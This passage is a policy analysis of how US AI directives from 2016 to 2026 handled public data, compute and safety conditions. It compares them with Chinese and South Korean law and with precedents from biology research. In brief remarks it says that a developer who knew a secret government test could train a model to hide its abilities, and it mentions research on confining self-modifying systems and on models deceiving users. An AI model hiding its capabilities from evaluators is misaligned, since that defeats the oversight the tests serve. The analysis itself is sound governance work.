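The Energy Department's DNA-screening clause goes back to an executive order that President Trump has since revoked. Four administrations have issued plans, orders and memoranda on AI since 2016, and most of the public data, computing and training that the US government offers AI developers has also survived each change. The safety conditions have been less durable. Several disappeared in 2025, and the safety measures that returned in 2026 deal with private companies' models rather than public resources.

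### Continuing, revoking and repurposing

A new directive continues an earlier provision if agencies still have to do the same thing for the same reason. It revokes the provision if it cancels the instruction, and repurposes it if agencies continue the same activity but the government gives a different reason for it. A single directive can do all three to different parts of an earlier one, so it is better to compare individual provisions than whole documents.

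An executive order is an instruction to agencies, and revoking it does not undo what they have already done. A programme can carry on if Congress has given the agency money and legal authority for it. Guidance stays available until the agency withdraws it, and awards already made keep their terms. But a duty that exists only because of the order, such as reviewing datasets by a certain date, ends when the order is revoked.

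Officials use a computing programme's stated purpose to choose between applicants and to write conditions. If the purpose is trustworthy AI, a proposal to test models for hidden abilities has an advantage. That advantage may disappear if the purpose becomes competition with China, even though the machines and the application form stay the same.

### The 2016 plan, the 2019 order and the 2020 Act

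*The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), which the National Science and Technology Council published under President Obama, set priorities for federal research. At the time, the government was spending about $1.1 billion a year on unclassified AI research. Its seven strategies included safety and security (the fourth), shared public datasets (the fifth) and the workforce (the seventh).

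The safety strategy was broad for 2016. It called for research on explaining AI systems' results, on checking that they meet their specifications and on attacks that contaminate training data. It also called for research on how to monitor and confine systems that might one day rewrite their own software. The council argued that companies would probably spend too little on some kinds of research because the benefits would go to everyone.

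These strategies ran in parallel. The plan called for "responsible access" to datasets and to resources for testing and training. Safety was a research topic under the plan, but researchers had no safety conditions to meet, so using public data to build a model did not create a duty to test it.

Later administrations kept this structure. The first Trump administration updated the plan in 2019 and added a strategy on partnerships with companies. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), issued under Biden, judged the 2019 strategies still broadly valid and added one on international cooperation. Both administrations kept safety as a research priority despite disagreeing about much else, but this was fairly easy because a research plan places no duties on companies.

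Executive Order 13859, the White House's *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), turned some of these goals into instructions. Section 5 directed agencies to give outside AI researchers more access to federal data and models "while protecting safety, security, privacy, and confidentiality". It also directed six agencies, including NSF and the Energy Department, to prioritize AI work on their supercomputers where appropriate. Section 6 gave the White House budget office 180 days to advise agencies on regulating AI, a deadline it missed by more than a year, and gave NIST the same time to plan federal work on technical standards.

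Section 7 made AI a priority in existing federal fellowships and gave preference to American citizens where the law allowed. The Energy Department's current laboratory placements for PhD students follow a similar policy but also admit permanent residents.

The 2019 order continued the 2016 plan's work on data but shifted the emphasis towards American leadership and the protection of US technology from rivals. Safety no longer had its own section and appeared mostly as a limit on opening up data. Agencies had to identify safety and security concerns, including those that might arise from combining datasets, a risk known elsewhere as the mosaic effect. Four years later, section 4.7 of President Biden's order turned that general concern into a scheduled review.

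Congress then put part of the policy into law, which a president cannot revoke by executive order. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 was part of a large defence bill that became law on 1 January 2021, after Congress overrode President Trump's veto, which concerned other parts of the bill. The Act ordered the study that led to NAIRR and directed NIST to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. According to Counsel Stack, it added a new chapter to the U.S. Code and a separate section to the law governing NIST.

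The law requires NIST to publish a risk framework, which helps explain why its AI Risk Management Framework has lasted under both parties. A president can still influence its contents. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST would still publish a framework, but it would cover a different set of risks.

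### What Executive Order 14110 added

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 covered both public provision and safety policy. Section 4.7 of the order required the security reviews of data. The order also gave NSF 90 days to launch a pilot of NAIRR and set the Energy Department a target of training 500 new AI researchers by 2025. It made NIST and other agencies responsible for much of the guidance described in the previous section, including the generative AI profile.

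The order's strongest safety measure applied to developers whether or not they used public resources. Its text in the Federal Register required companies training the most powerful models to tell the Commerce Department about their plans, their protection of model weights and the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10²⁶ FLOP for most models but 10²³ FLOP for those trained mainly on biological sequences, because such models could be dangerous at a much smaller size.

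The lower threshold could have affected a company like the protein start-up. At the speed assumed earlier for Isambard-AI's chips, 10²³ FLOP takes

10²³ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10⁸ GPU-seconds,

or about 70,000 GPU hours. That is a large allocation but not an impossible one. The biggest award in Britain's 2026 call would cover it twenty times, and ESM3 used about ten times as much computing as the threshold. An American company training at that scale in 2024 would have had to report to the government even if it paid for every hour itself.

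The order required companies to report test results but did not require them to reach a particular score. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring regular reports in September 2024, but had not finished it when President Biden left office.

### The revocation and the survival of NAIRR

President Trump revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which described some existing AI policies as barriers to innovation. It required officials to review actions taken under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind those that conflicted with a new policy of American "dominance" in AI, while the rest could stay in place.

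The NAIRR pilot, which NSF had opened in January 2024, a few days before the Biden order's deadline, had been running for a year when the order was revoked, and it has kept growing since. It also outlasted a national-security memorandum that President Biden signed in October 2024, which had directed NSF to use NAIRR to spread computing and data to universities, non-profits and independent researchers. President Trump rescinded that memorandum in June 2026, and three months later NSF announced the centre that will make the programme permanent.

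Several things favoured keeping NAIRR. NSF has its own legal authority to fund research infrastructure, so it could continue the programme without the order. Congress had asked for the original study, although it had not created the programme. Much of the computing came from machines that agencies already ran and from company donations, so ending the pilot would have saved little money. The pilot was also useful to a government that wanted more AI research.

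The AI Action Plan endorsed NAIRR but changed its purpose. It called for NSF to build a "lean and sustainable" organisation to run NAIRR, and for technology companies to provide researchers with more computing, models and data through the pilot. The Biden order had listed the pilot among its measures for innovation and competition, but had also linked it to promoting safe and trustworthy AI, an aim NSF stressed in its first call for proposals. The Action Plan placed NAIRR among its measures to encourage open-source and open-weight models. A researcher studying AI safety can still apply, but can no longer cite a presidential order that makes safety one of the programme's aims.

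### The AI Action Plan and the Genesis order

In *White House Launches AI Action Plan and Executive Orders*, De Bianchi and Lerman (2025) describe the AI Action Plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Three executive orders accompanied the plan, including the one that cancelled the testing terms for data centres on federal land. The plan recommends actions but doesn't order them, so an agency can ignore a recommendation without breaking any rule.

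The plan kept more safety policy than its title, *Winning the Race*, suggests. It called for research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and for the government to evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks. It assigned the evaluations to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute. The government kept the office's testing work when it changed the name, but concentrated that work on security and competition.

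On synthetic DNA, the plan went further than the Biden order. It recommended that all institutions with federal research funding buy from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and that agencies enforce this instead of relying on voluntary statements. Eight months later, the award terms in the Energy Department's call for proposals still accepted a supplier's own statement.

The earlier directives on the AI workforce were mostly about researchers, students and users of AI. The Action Plan also covers electricians and heating and cooling technicians, because the country needs them to build data centres.

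The Genesis order of November 2025 combined data and computing in one platform and attached strict security and vetting rules, but it did not require anyone to test finished models. The table shows what happened to each kind of provision.

| Step | Data | Compute | Workforce | Safety testing | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 research plan | Shared datasets as a goal | Shared testing and training resources as a goal | Study of future needs | A research topic | Standards and benchmarks as a goal |
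| 2019 order | Wider access, with safeguards | Priority for AI on federal machines | Priority in fellowships, with preference for citizens | No duty | Advice to regulators and a plan for standards |
| 2020 Act | Part of the NAIRR study | NAIRR study | Support for AI education | No duty | NIST must write a voluntary framework |
| 2023 order | Security reviews before release | NAIRR pilot | Target of 500 new researchers | Companies must report results for the largest models | Generative AI profile, DNA screening |
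| January 2025 orders | Review duty ends | NAIRR continues | No direct change | Reporting duty ends | Existing documents open to review |
| July 2025 Action Plan | More AI-ready data | Permanent body to run NAIRR | Adds skilled trades | Government evaluates security risks | NIST to revise its framework |
| November 2025 Genesis order | Shared platform with access rules | Same platform | Fellowships and training at laboratories | No duty | Binding security rules for users |

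The data and compute columns show fairly steady expansion, apart from the loss of the security reviews. The safety testing duty, by contrast, began in 2023 and ended about fifteen months later.

### The return of safety measures in 2026

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed officials to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

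The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the new order's tasks resemble tasks in the Biden order, which President Trump had revoked a little over sixteen months earlier. But the Biden order required reports and measured computing in FLOP, while the new order asks for voluntary access and measures what models can do. Measuring ability is probably the better way to find dangerous models, since a developer can make a model more capable without using much more computing. However, developers can decline to give access, so the new order may miss the models it is meant to find.

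The order does not open any public dataset or offer computing time to outside developers. The closest it comes is an instruction to look for existing grant money that could support AI tools for finding software flaws. It also encourages agencies to help users such as rural hospitals and community banks get cybersecurity tools, sometimes including frontier models. These measures help people who defend computer systems rather than those who need resources to train a model. The review would probably not cover a protein model, because the test is about cyber abilities.

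The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) followed three days later. It does deal with data and compute, but for the government's own military, intelligence and other security agencies. Officials had 90 days to write a plan for giving these agencies enough advanced computing, including new high-security facilities and a range for testing AI. They had 120 days to start exchanging data and models between agencies, across several secure environments.

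The memorandum could indirectly affect outside researchers. It directs the Energy Department to use the Genesis Mission to develop AI for national security, including through partnerships with companies. If security projects take a larger share of the platform, civilian teams may get less time on it and face stricter rules for working alongside those projects. The memorandum contains no guarantee for civilian users. It also offers companies help with vetting their staff, so government checks on AI researchers could spread beyond the national laboratories.

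The memorandum also requires that AI systems the agencies adopt be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that officials develop standard ways of testing them. These rules cover what the government buys and uses, so a university that receives an allocation does not have to meet them.

The third measure was an accord between President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies monitor what their models can do and how they behave, including risks from cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. Independent board members receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

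These are sensible precautions, and the outside auditor would address some of the weaknesses of voluntary guidance. But the accord creates no legal requirement, though President Trump described it as morally binding, and it does not involve public data or compute. The sixth company, Nvidia, is a major donor to NAIRR and Genesis, but those donations do not depend on its promises in the accord. On the same day, President Trump signed *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order for agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

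### The unpublished framework

The June order gave officials until 1 August to design the framework for voluntary reviews. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that they had met the deadline but would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By 6 October Democrats were pressing for answers, Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*.

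Secrecy about the test questions is easy to defend, because a developer who knew them could train a model to hide its abilities, but it is harder to defend secrecy about which models the framework covers and what the government may do with them. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists both of these points as still unclear in mid-October, along with whether companies could share their models with other governments, such as Britain's, whose AI Security Institute also tests models before their release.

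Critics also doubt that the framework is voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that it is voluntary "in name only". The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, but a company may still reasonably consider the consequences of refusing. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. That power gives the government a strong position in any discussion about early access.

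Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy", in which the government deals with companies case by case without clear rules. Conditions on public resources are clearer in one respect, because an applicant to Isambard-AI or NIH can usually read the main terms before deciding whether to accept them.

### China and South Korea

The United States usually supports developers and imposes safety duties through separate instruments, or through separate parts of an order that a later president can revoke. China and South Korea have each put both into a single text.

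Seven Chinese government agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. Article 6 provides for public training-data platforms, more sharing of computing resources and the gradual opening of public data according to its type and sensitivity. Article 7 requires developers to train on lawfully obtained data and respect intellectual property and personal information. Services able to influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Providers must also uphold "core socialist values", so the Chinese concept of safety includes political control of model output.

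The duties mostly apply to companies because they offer a service to the public in China, not because they accept state support. A company that trained its chatbot entirely on its own machines would still have to meet them. A Chinese protein start-up that used public computing for internal research would be largely exempt, because the measures exclude organisations that do not offer generative services to the public.

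South Korea's national legislature passed the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. The act directs the government to support the production and sharing of training data, help small firms and research institutes use AI data centres, and develop skilled workers. It also gives the country's AI safety institute a legal basis. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP may have to assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. The act sets other duties for AI in sensitive areas such as health care and hiring, and requires that users be told they are dealing with AI.

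The compute threshold for this duty is far above what public allocations provide. The entire Isambard-AI machine would need about a year and a half to reach it. A South Korean protein company could therefore receive public data and compute without being subject to the duty, even if its model were more dangerous than a much larger chatbot. The 2023 American order, which set a lower threshold for biology, would have been more likely to cover the company.

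South Korea does link support to safety in one useful way, by allowing the government to help small companies pay for voluntary testing and certification. Developers also have safety duties, but enforcement began with a grace period of at least a year before fines, and the maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000.

Putting public resources and safety duties in the same text does not automatically make the duties conditions on the resources. The main advantage of combining them may be durability. A South Korean president who wanted to keep the data centres but remove the safety duties would have to persuade the legislature to amend the Act, whereas President Trump needed only his own signature. China's measures are easier to change than South Korea's Act, because government agencies wrote them and could rewrite them.

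### Retreat, continuity or a shift to security

EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), a statement by a US privacy group, presents the June memorandum as part of a retreat and says it pays "lip service" to constitutional rights. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), written for military readers, also describes a move from careful governance towards rapid adoption, but in more neutral terms.

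The record on public resources partly supports this reading. The government cancelled the data reviews, the testing terms for federal land and the reporting duty for large models without replacing any of them with a binding rule. But the first two had achieved little that outsiders could see, and only the reporting duty had clearly begun to operate. Much of what the government cancelled had never had a chance to work, so it is hard to say how much safety the country lost.

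There is also a good argument that the newer directives continue earlier policy. The Congressional Research Service judges that the June order broadly continues a federal approach based on voluntary tests, partnerships with companies and existing agency powers. NAIRR, the NIST framework and the DNA-screening clause all survived a change of president. This argument is convincing for the resources but less so for safety, because a programme can keep its computers and users while losing its only condition concerning the models those users build.

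The same analysis describes a shift in focus from AI safety to AI security. Conditions on public data and compute fit this description well, since the security conditions grew stricter while the accompanying safety conditions disappeared. NIH announced its stricter cybersecurity standard for genomic data in 2024, under President Biden, and it took effect five days after President Trump returned to office. The Justice Department's rule on bulk data also began under Biden and came into force under Trump. NIH then barred institutions in six countries, and the Genesis order called for the highest standards of vetting.

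However, part of the shift is in vocabulary. The Congressional Research Service gives aligning AI with human values as an example of safety, and protecting AI from cyberattacks as an example of security. A government test of whether a model can break into computers fits neither category neatly. It measures the harm the finished system could do, so it would count as a safety condition if an agency required it in return for computing time, even though the White House calls it security. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls the new benchmark a sturdier basis for reviewing models than the Biden order. That may be true for cyberattacks, where a model's success or failure is fairly easy to measure.

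The 2023 order had a reporting threshold for biological models, a review of public datasets and a programme for screening DNA orders. Only the screening has a clear successor. The 2026 benchmark measures cyber abilities, and the September accord leaves biological risks to the companies that signed it, which mostly build general-purpose models. A small laboratory that trains a specialised protein model with public data on a public machine has less contact with federal safety policy now than it would have had in 2024.

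## Can conditions on public resources change what developers do?

A developer can escape a condition on public data or compute by doing without the resource, so conditions have most force over developers with few alternatives. The case for using them to make AI safer depends on five premises:

1. Developers want the resource.
2. They cannot easily get it elsewhere.
3. The government can check whether they meet the condition.
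4. The government will withdraw access if they do not.
5. The condition addresses the risk that matters.

If the first four premises are true of a developer, it has good reason to comply. Its compliance makes people safer only if the fifth is also true. The argument can therefore hold for a university laboratory but not for OpenAI.

### Demand for data and compute

Researchers want both government compute and government data. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) has received more requests than it has approved, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports about 47,200 requests for NIH's restricted human genomic data in fiscal year 2023.

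Some institutions also change their behaviour to keep their access. Wake Forest CTSI, a medical research institute in North Carolina, had to pause its researchers' use of NIH's restricted data in October 2025, according to its notice *Important Update on NIH Data Access and Security Compliance* (2025). It was already working towards the required security standard but sped up because of new NIH rules, as the argument predicts. However, an IT department could work through a published list of controls, and no comparable list exists for making a protein model safe.

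### Public budgets and private spending

The largest companies can spend far more on computing than any public programme. Goldman (2026), in *Big Tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year*, reported in April that capital spending by the four biggest data-centre companies would approach $700 billion in 2026, up from just over $200 billion in 2024. By October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend a combined total of as much as $740 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026).

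| Public programme | Amount | Time the four companies take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR Operations Center | $35 million over five years | 25 minutes |
| NAIRR as its task force proposed it | $2.6 billion over six years | 31 hours |
| Britain's investment in public computing | Up to £2 billion (about $2.7 billion) | 32 hours |
| Federal agencies' commitments to the Genesis Mission | More than $5 billion | 2½ days |
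| EU fund for AI gigafactories | €20 billion (about $23 billion) | 11 days |

The comparison is rough because the corporate figures include warehouses and offices, while some of the public figures cover several years and include staff costs. Correcting for these differences would still leave a large gap.

A frontier developer therefore has little reason to accept conditions in return for public compute, since training one of its models would take years even on the whole of Isambard-AI. To influence such a company, a government needs a law or something else the company wants. The Biden administration offered federal land but apparently never signed a lease. California used a law, SB-53. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) described it while it was still a bill, which proposed a public reserve of computing called CalCompute. The version that became law the month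 after publication also required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, whether or not they use CalCompute.

Few academic AI researchers, by contrast, have money to rent GPUs. A university group that loses its public compute allocation may have to abandon its project, so it will accept fairly demanding terms.

The market price of an allocation limits what a government can ask of small firms. If a GPU hour costs $4, the 20,000 hours that a British start-up might receive are worth $80,000. If outside testing of its model cost $100,000, the start-up would do better to rent the chips and skip the test. Developers who expected to fail the test would have the strongest reason to leave the programme. A government could pay for the test, as South Korea helps small companies do, or require one only for the largest awards. At the same assumed price, Britain's 1.4 million hours would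 cost about $5.6 million, which few start-ups could afford.

### Whether data gives more leverage than compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, make a detailed case for governing AI through compute. A large cluster of AI chips is hard to hide because it needs so much power and cooling. Whoever holds the chips can stop other people from using them, and inspectors can count them and measure their speed. The supply chain is also unusually concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and relies on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, produces. Data is harder to control because anyone who has downloaded a file can easily copy it.

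Their argument is about the world's supply of advanced chips, and it is much weaker for public compute. A government that controlled that supply could prevent a developer from training a large model anywhere, but one that owns a single supercomputer can only keep the developer off that machine, and the developer can rent similar chips from a cloud company.

Restricted government data is much harder to replace. No company can sell the start-up NIH's controlled-access genomes, so if the start-up needs them, it has to accept NIH's terms. This leverage weakens once the data has been copied. UK Biobank, for example, has little hold over institutions that have not confirmed deleting the data they downloaded. A secure environment removes much of this problem, because a researcher who loses her login also loses access to the data.

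Unique data in a secure environment therefore probably gives a government more leverage than compute does, even over the largest companies. The data holder could also refuse to let a trained model leave the environment until someone had tested it for dangerous abilities, just as it already checks tables for private information before releasing them.

This leverage is limited to products that need the data. A company building a general-purpose chatbot can manage without NIH's genomes, and a drug company may be able to buy similar records from a private hospital group. Open data, such as the Protein Data Bank, provides no leverage.

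### Checking whether users comply

AI training is easier to oversee on public compute than in private data centres. A public supercomputer's operator can already monitor the work and check who logged in. Sastry's group points out that finding a private data centre does not reveal which models its customers are training. The owner would have to monitor its customers and report what they were doing, which raises privacy concerns.

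It is harder to tell whether conditions can change what the finished model can do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that policies that govern AI through compute assume, without demonstrating it, that the necessary controls are technically feasible. Davies and Vipra (2025) reached a similar view of public programmes in *Computing Commons*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, for which they interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts. They recommend that governments explore requiring users to publish their findings, share trained models and carry out safety tests. But they describe the mechanisms for imposing such conditions as "underdeveloped", and note that universities, research funders and regulators hold many of the relevant powers.

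They also warn that a government has less control over how people use computing power when it subsidises private suppliers. This is a drawback of India's programme and of Britain's plan to buy cloud capacity. A cloud company that earns money from every GPU hour has little reason to look for breaches of the conditions when finding one would mean losing a customer.

The data programmes show that a provider can miss violations even when its rules are clear. GAO found that NIH did not routinely audit whether users encrypted its genomic data or protected their servers. NIH learned of violations from annual reports, researchers who admitted mistakes and whistleblowers. UK Biobank's tools for finding exposed data online did not detect the listings on Xianyu. The independent expert who advised the UK Biobank inquiry concluded that the charity might never have known about the sales without the anonymous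 tip.

Better monitoring is possible. NIH's All of Us programme, which is collecting health and genetic data from more than a million people, keeps its users on a cloud platform that raises an alarm if someone moves a large amount of data. The programme also carries out random audits. NIH told GAO that the volume of its genomic research would make comprehensive checks difficult. But auditing 1% of a year's requests would mean about 470 audits, and every user would know they might be audited. NIH cited GAO's recommendation for proactive monitoring in its draft data policy of December 2025, according to the Federal Register.

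UK Biobank is changing its approach too. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a Chinese news report from November, describes plans to vet researchers and institutions more thoroughly, monitor them more actively and impose stronger sanctions. Its research platform is reopening in stages, and the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a session on 16 December about what they may now export from it.

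### Withdrawing access

Governments and data holders do suspend people's access for breaking conditions. NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018) lists 38 cases from 2007 to July 2018. Several were NIH's own mistakes, such as labelling datasets with the wrong restrictions, but in at least 11 cases NIH suspended a researcher's access for one to six months. One researcher lost access for a month after emailing unencrypted data to approved colleagues. Another lost access for six months after putting restricted data on a sharing site, where three unapproved people downloaded it.

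NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations* compares the 38 cases with 42,292 approved requests, which gives a rate of about 0.1% for discovered violations. The true rate could be much higher. GAO counted 40 confirmed violations from July 2018 to May 2024, eight of which led to penalties. Ten were only failures to cite a database in a publication, and NIH was often lenient with researchers who reported and corrected their own mistakes. Leniency makes sense when the provider depends on users to report themselves, but it also weakens the threat of penalties.

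Suppose that NIH detects one in five deliberate breaches, punishes half of those and always suspends the researcher for 26 weeks. The expected loss from a breach is then

0.2 × 0.5 × 26 = 2.6 weeks of access.

The two probabilities are invented, and the calculation leaves out damage to a researcher's reputation, which may matter more than the suspension. But a six-month suspension is a weak deterrent if researchers think they are unlikely to face it. Doubling the chance of detection would deter them as much as doubling the length of the suspension, and would also stop some leaks sooner.

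The UK Biobank closure shows that a government will act quickly in a public scandal. Three days after ministers learned of the listings, UK Biobank shut its platform at the government's request. It also banned the hospitals involved. The closure was mainly meant to stop more data leaving, and nearly all the researchers who lost access had no connection with the leak. Users who expect to lose access because of other people's breaches gain less by following the rules themselves.

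None of the main public computing programmes appears to have published a case of withdrawing an allocation because a user's model was unsafe. This is unsurprising, since they have hardly any safety conditions for a user to break. If they adopted such conditions, they would have to enforce them before training finished, because a developer who already has the weights loses little when the operator closes her account.

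### Whether conditions reach the main risks

There is a good argument for intervening during training. Sastry and colleagues note that people can run a finished model on relatively few chips, which makes copies hard to find, and that thieves may steal the weights even if the developer never publishes them. A condition that applies before the weights exist avoids these problems.

The most capable general-purpose models come from companies that do not need public compute, so conditions on it cannot do much about cyberattacks or loss of control involving those models. Conditions are more promising for specialised biological models, which are much cheaper to train, but private compute has been enough for some leading developers of these models too. EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3 as a company, and the non-profit Arc Institute trained the largest version of Evo 2 on more than 2,000 H100 chips in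 Nvidia's cloud, so a safety condition on NAIRR or Isambard-AI would not have applied to either model.

The best reply is that the next such models may come from groups that need government help. A university could already train a model like ESM3 with Britain's largest compute award. Developers may also need new experimental data about pathogens, which governments largely fund. A condition on that data would apply even to companies that have their own chips.

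Governments can also influence AI development by choosing which projects to support. Sastry's group calls this allocation, and it needs less enforcement than a ban because the researchers already want to do the work. In its *UK Compute Roadmap*, the UK government directs computing power towards national research priorities and guarantees a share to the AI Security Institute. The institute has since helped run the data-filtering experiments on Isambard-AI. These improved knowledge about safety but did not restrain careless developers.

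### When companies supply the government

The argument for conditions assumes that developers depend on the government, but the Genesis Mission also depends on developers. According to Wilkinson, the AI tools and computing credits that companies had pledged by October were worth about eight times as much as the mission's public call for research teams. The Energy Department would have to pay close to the market price to replace them, whatever they cost the companies.

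This weakens the department's bargaining position. If officials required every company supplying models to the platform to share its dangerous-capability test results, a donor that objected could withdraw its credits. Scientists who had built their work around its models would then have to start again. There is no public evidence that a donor has threatened to do this, but officials might still ask for less because they know that one could.

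*Genesis Mission’s Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026) quotes Nilanjan Sengupta of the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, who defends the arrangement. He calls it "less about money and more about building something together", but expects that "the revenue will flow" later. His company works in the same market, so he is not neutral.

His second remark still suggests a better defence than his first. A company that hopes to earn revenue from the government has a reason to please it. The laboratories also have unpublished data, rare instruments and scientists who can tell whether a model's answer is right. The department could require safety tests in return for access to these, or in its first paid contracts. The department would be wise to do so early, because its bargaining position will weaken as scientists get used to one company's tools.

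Donated access can also help safety researchers directly. The British research organisation GovAI (2023) argued that public compute is valuable partly because academics can use it to scrutinise frontier models, but that access to companies' existing models might achieve this more directly. A researcher studying how a commercial model deceives its users needs the model more than thousands of GPUs. However, the company decides which models she can study and for how long. Even if a public programme guarantees her computing time, the company can still withdraw her access to the model.

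Davies and Vipra suggest ways to limit companies' influence over public programmes. Independent boards with members from universities, civil society and smaller firms could advise on allocations, and governments could publish their criteria for funding decisions. They also recommend "cooling off" periods before officials take jobs with companies they have dealt with. These measures would make favours easier to spot, but a programme would still lose its donated computing if the company withdrew it.

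### Two precedents from biology

In 1976 NIH issued guidelines on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different sources. Leading biologists had already called for a pause in some experiments with it. The guidelines set a level of physical containment for each type of experiment and require institutions to establish biosafety committees.

The NIH guidelines for recombinant-DNA research apply unusually widely. If an institution receives any NIH support for such research, all of its recombinant-DNA research must follow the guidelines, even when a private company pays for it. If a project violates them, NIH can suspend or end funding for that project and for other recombinant-DNA research at the same institution. Many companies that took no NIH money also followed the guidelines voluntarily. They had practical reasons to, since Congress was considering legislation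 in the late 1970s and Cambridge, Massachusetts, had turned the guidelines into local law.

The record on compliance is mixed. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without the necessary approval, and NIH later cut off some of his funding. But after Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene-therapy trial in 1999, NIH reminded researchers running similar trials to report serious adverse events. Of the 691 reports they sent in, only 39 had been submitted promptly, as the guidelines required. The threat of losing NIH money had not been enough to make researchers report problems that NIH was not looking for.

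A similar rule for AI could require a university that accepts a public allocation of computing to test every powerful biological model it trains, on any machine. A research group then couldn't avoid the test by renting chips elsewhere. The rule would face legal difficulties if it reached too far beyond the programme that paid for the computing.

The analogy is weakest for companies. NIH was the main funder of American biomedical research in the 1970s, whereas industry now produces most notable AI models. Laboratory containment is also easier to inspect than a model's abilities. A safety officer can check for the right cabinets and air filters, but there is no agreed way to measure how much a protein model would help someone make a weapon.

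The funding condition on DNA synthesis works differently, through suppliers, who must screen orders to keep federally funded customers. But companies founded the industry's main screening group in 2009, long before the federal requirement was due to take effect in April 2025, so the condition cannot be the main reason that suppliers screen. The MIT researchers also showed, by placing disguised orders, that suppliers can promise to screen and still not screen effectively.

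President Trump's May 2025 order called for tougher enforcement in the revised framework, including the loss of federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. That is ten times the longest suspension in NIH's list of data violations. The penalty could make researchers more careful about which suppliers they buy from, but it would not directly affect a supplier whose customers receive no federal money.

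The same approach could extend a condition on public compute to the private cloud. GovAI proposed in 2023 that computing providers check the identity of a small number of customers, much as banks do. A government could require its award holders to rent any extra computing only from companies that make these checks. This would put less pressure on the largest cloud companies than on DNA suppliers, which depend on biologists with public grants for much of their business. The cloud companies could lose every academic customer with little effect on theirs.
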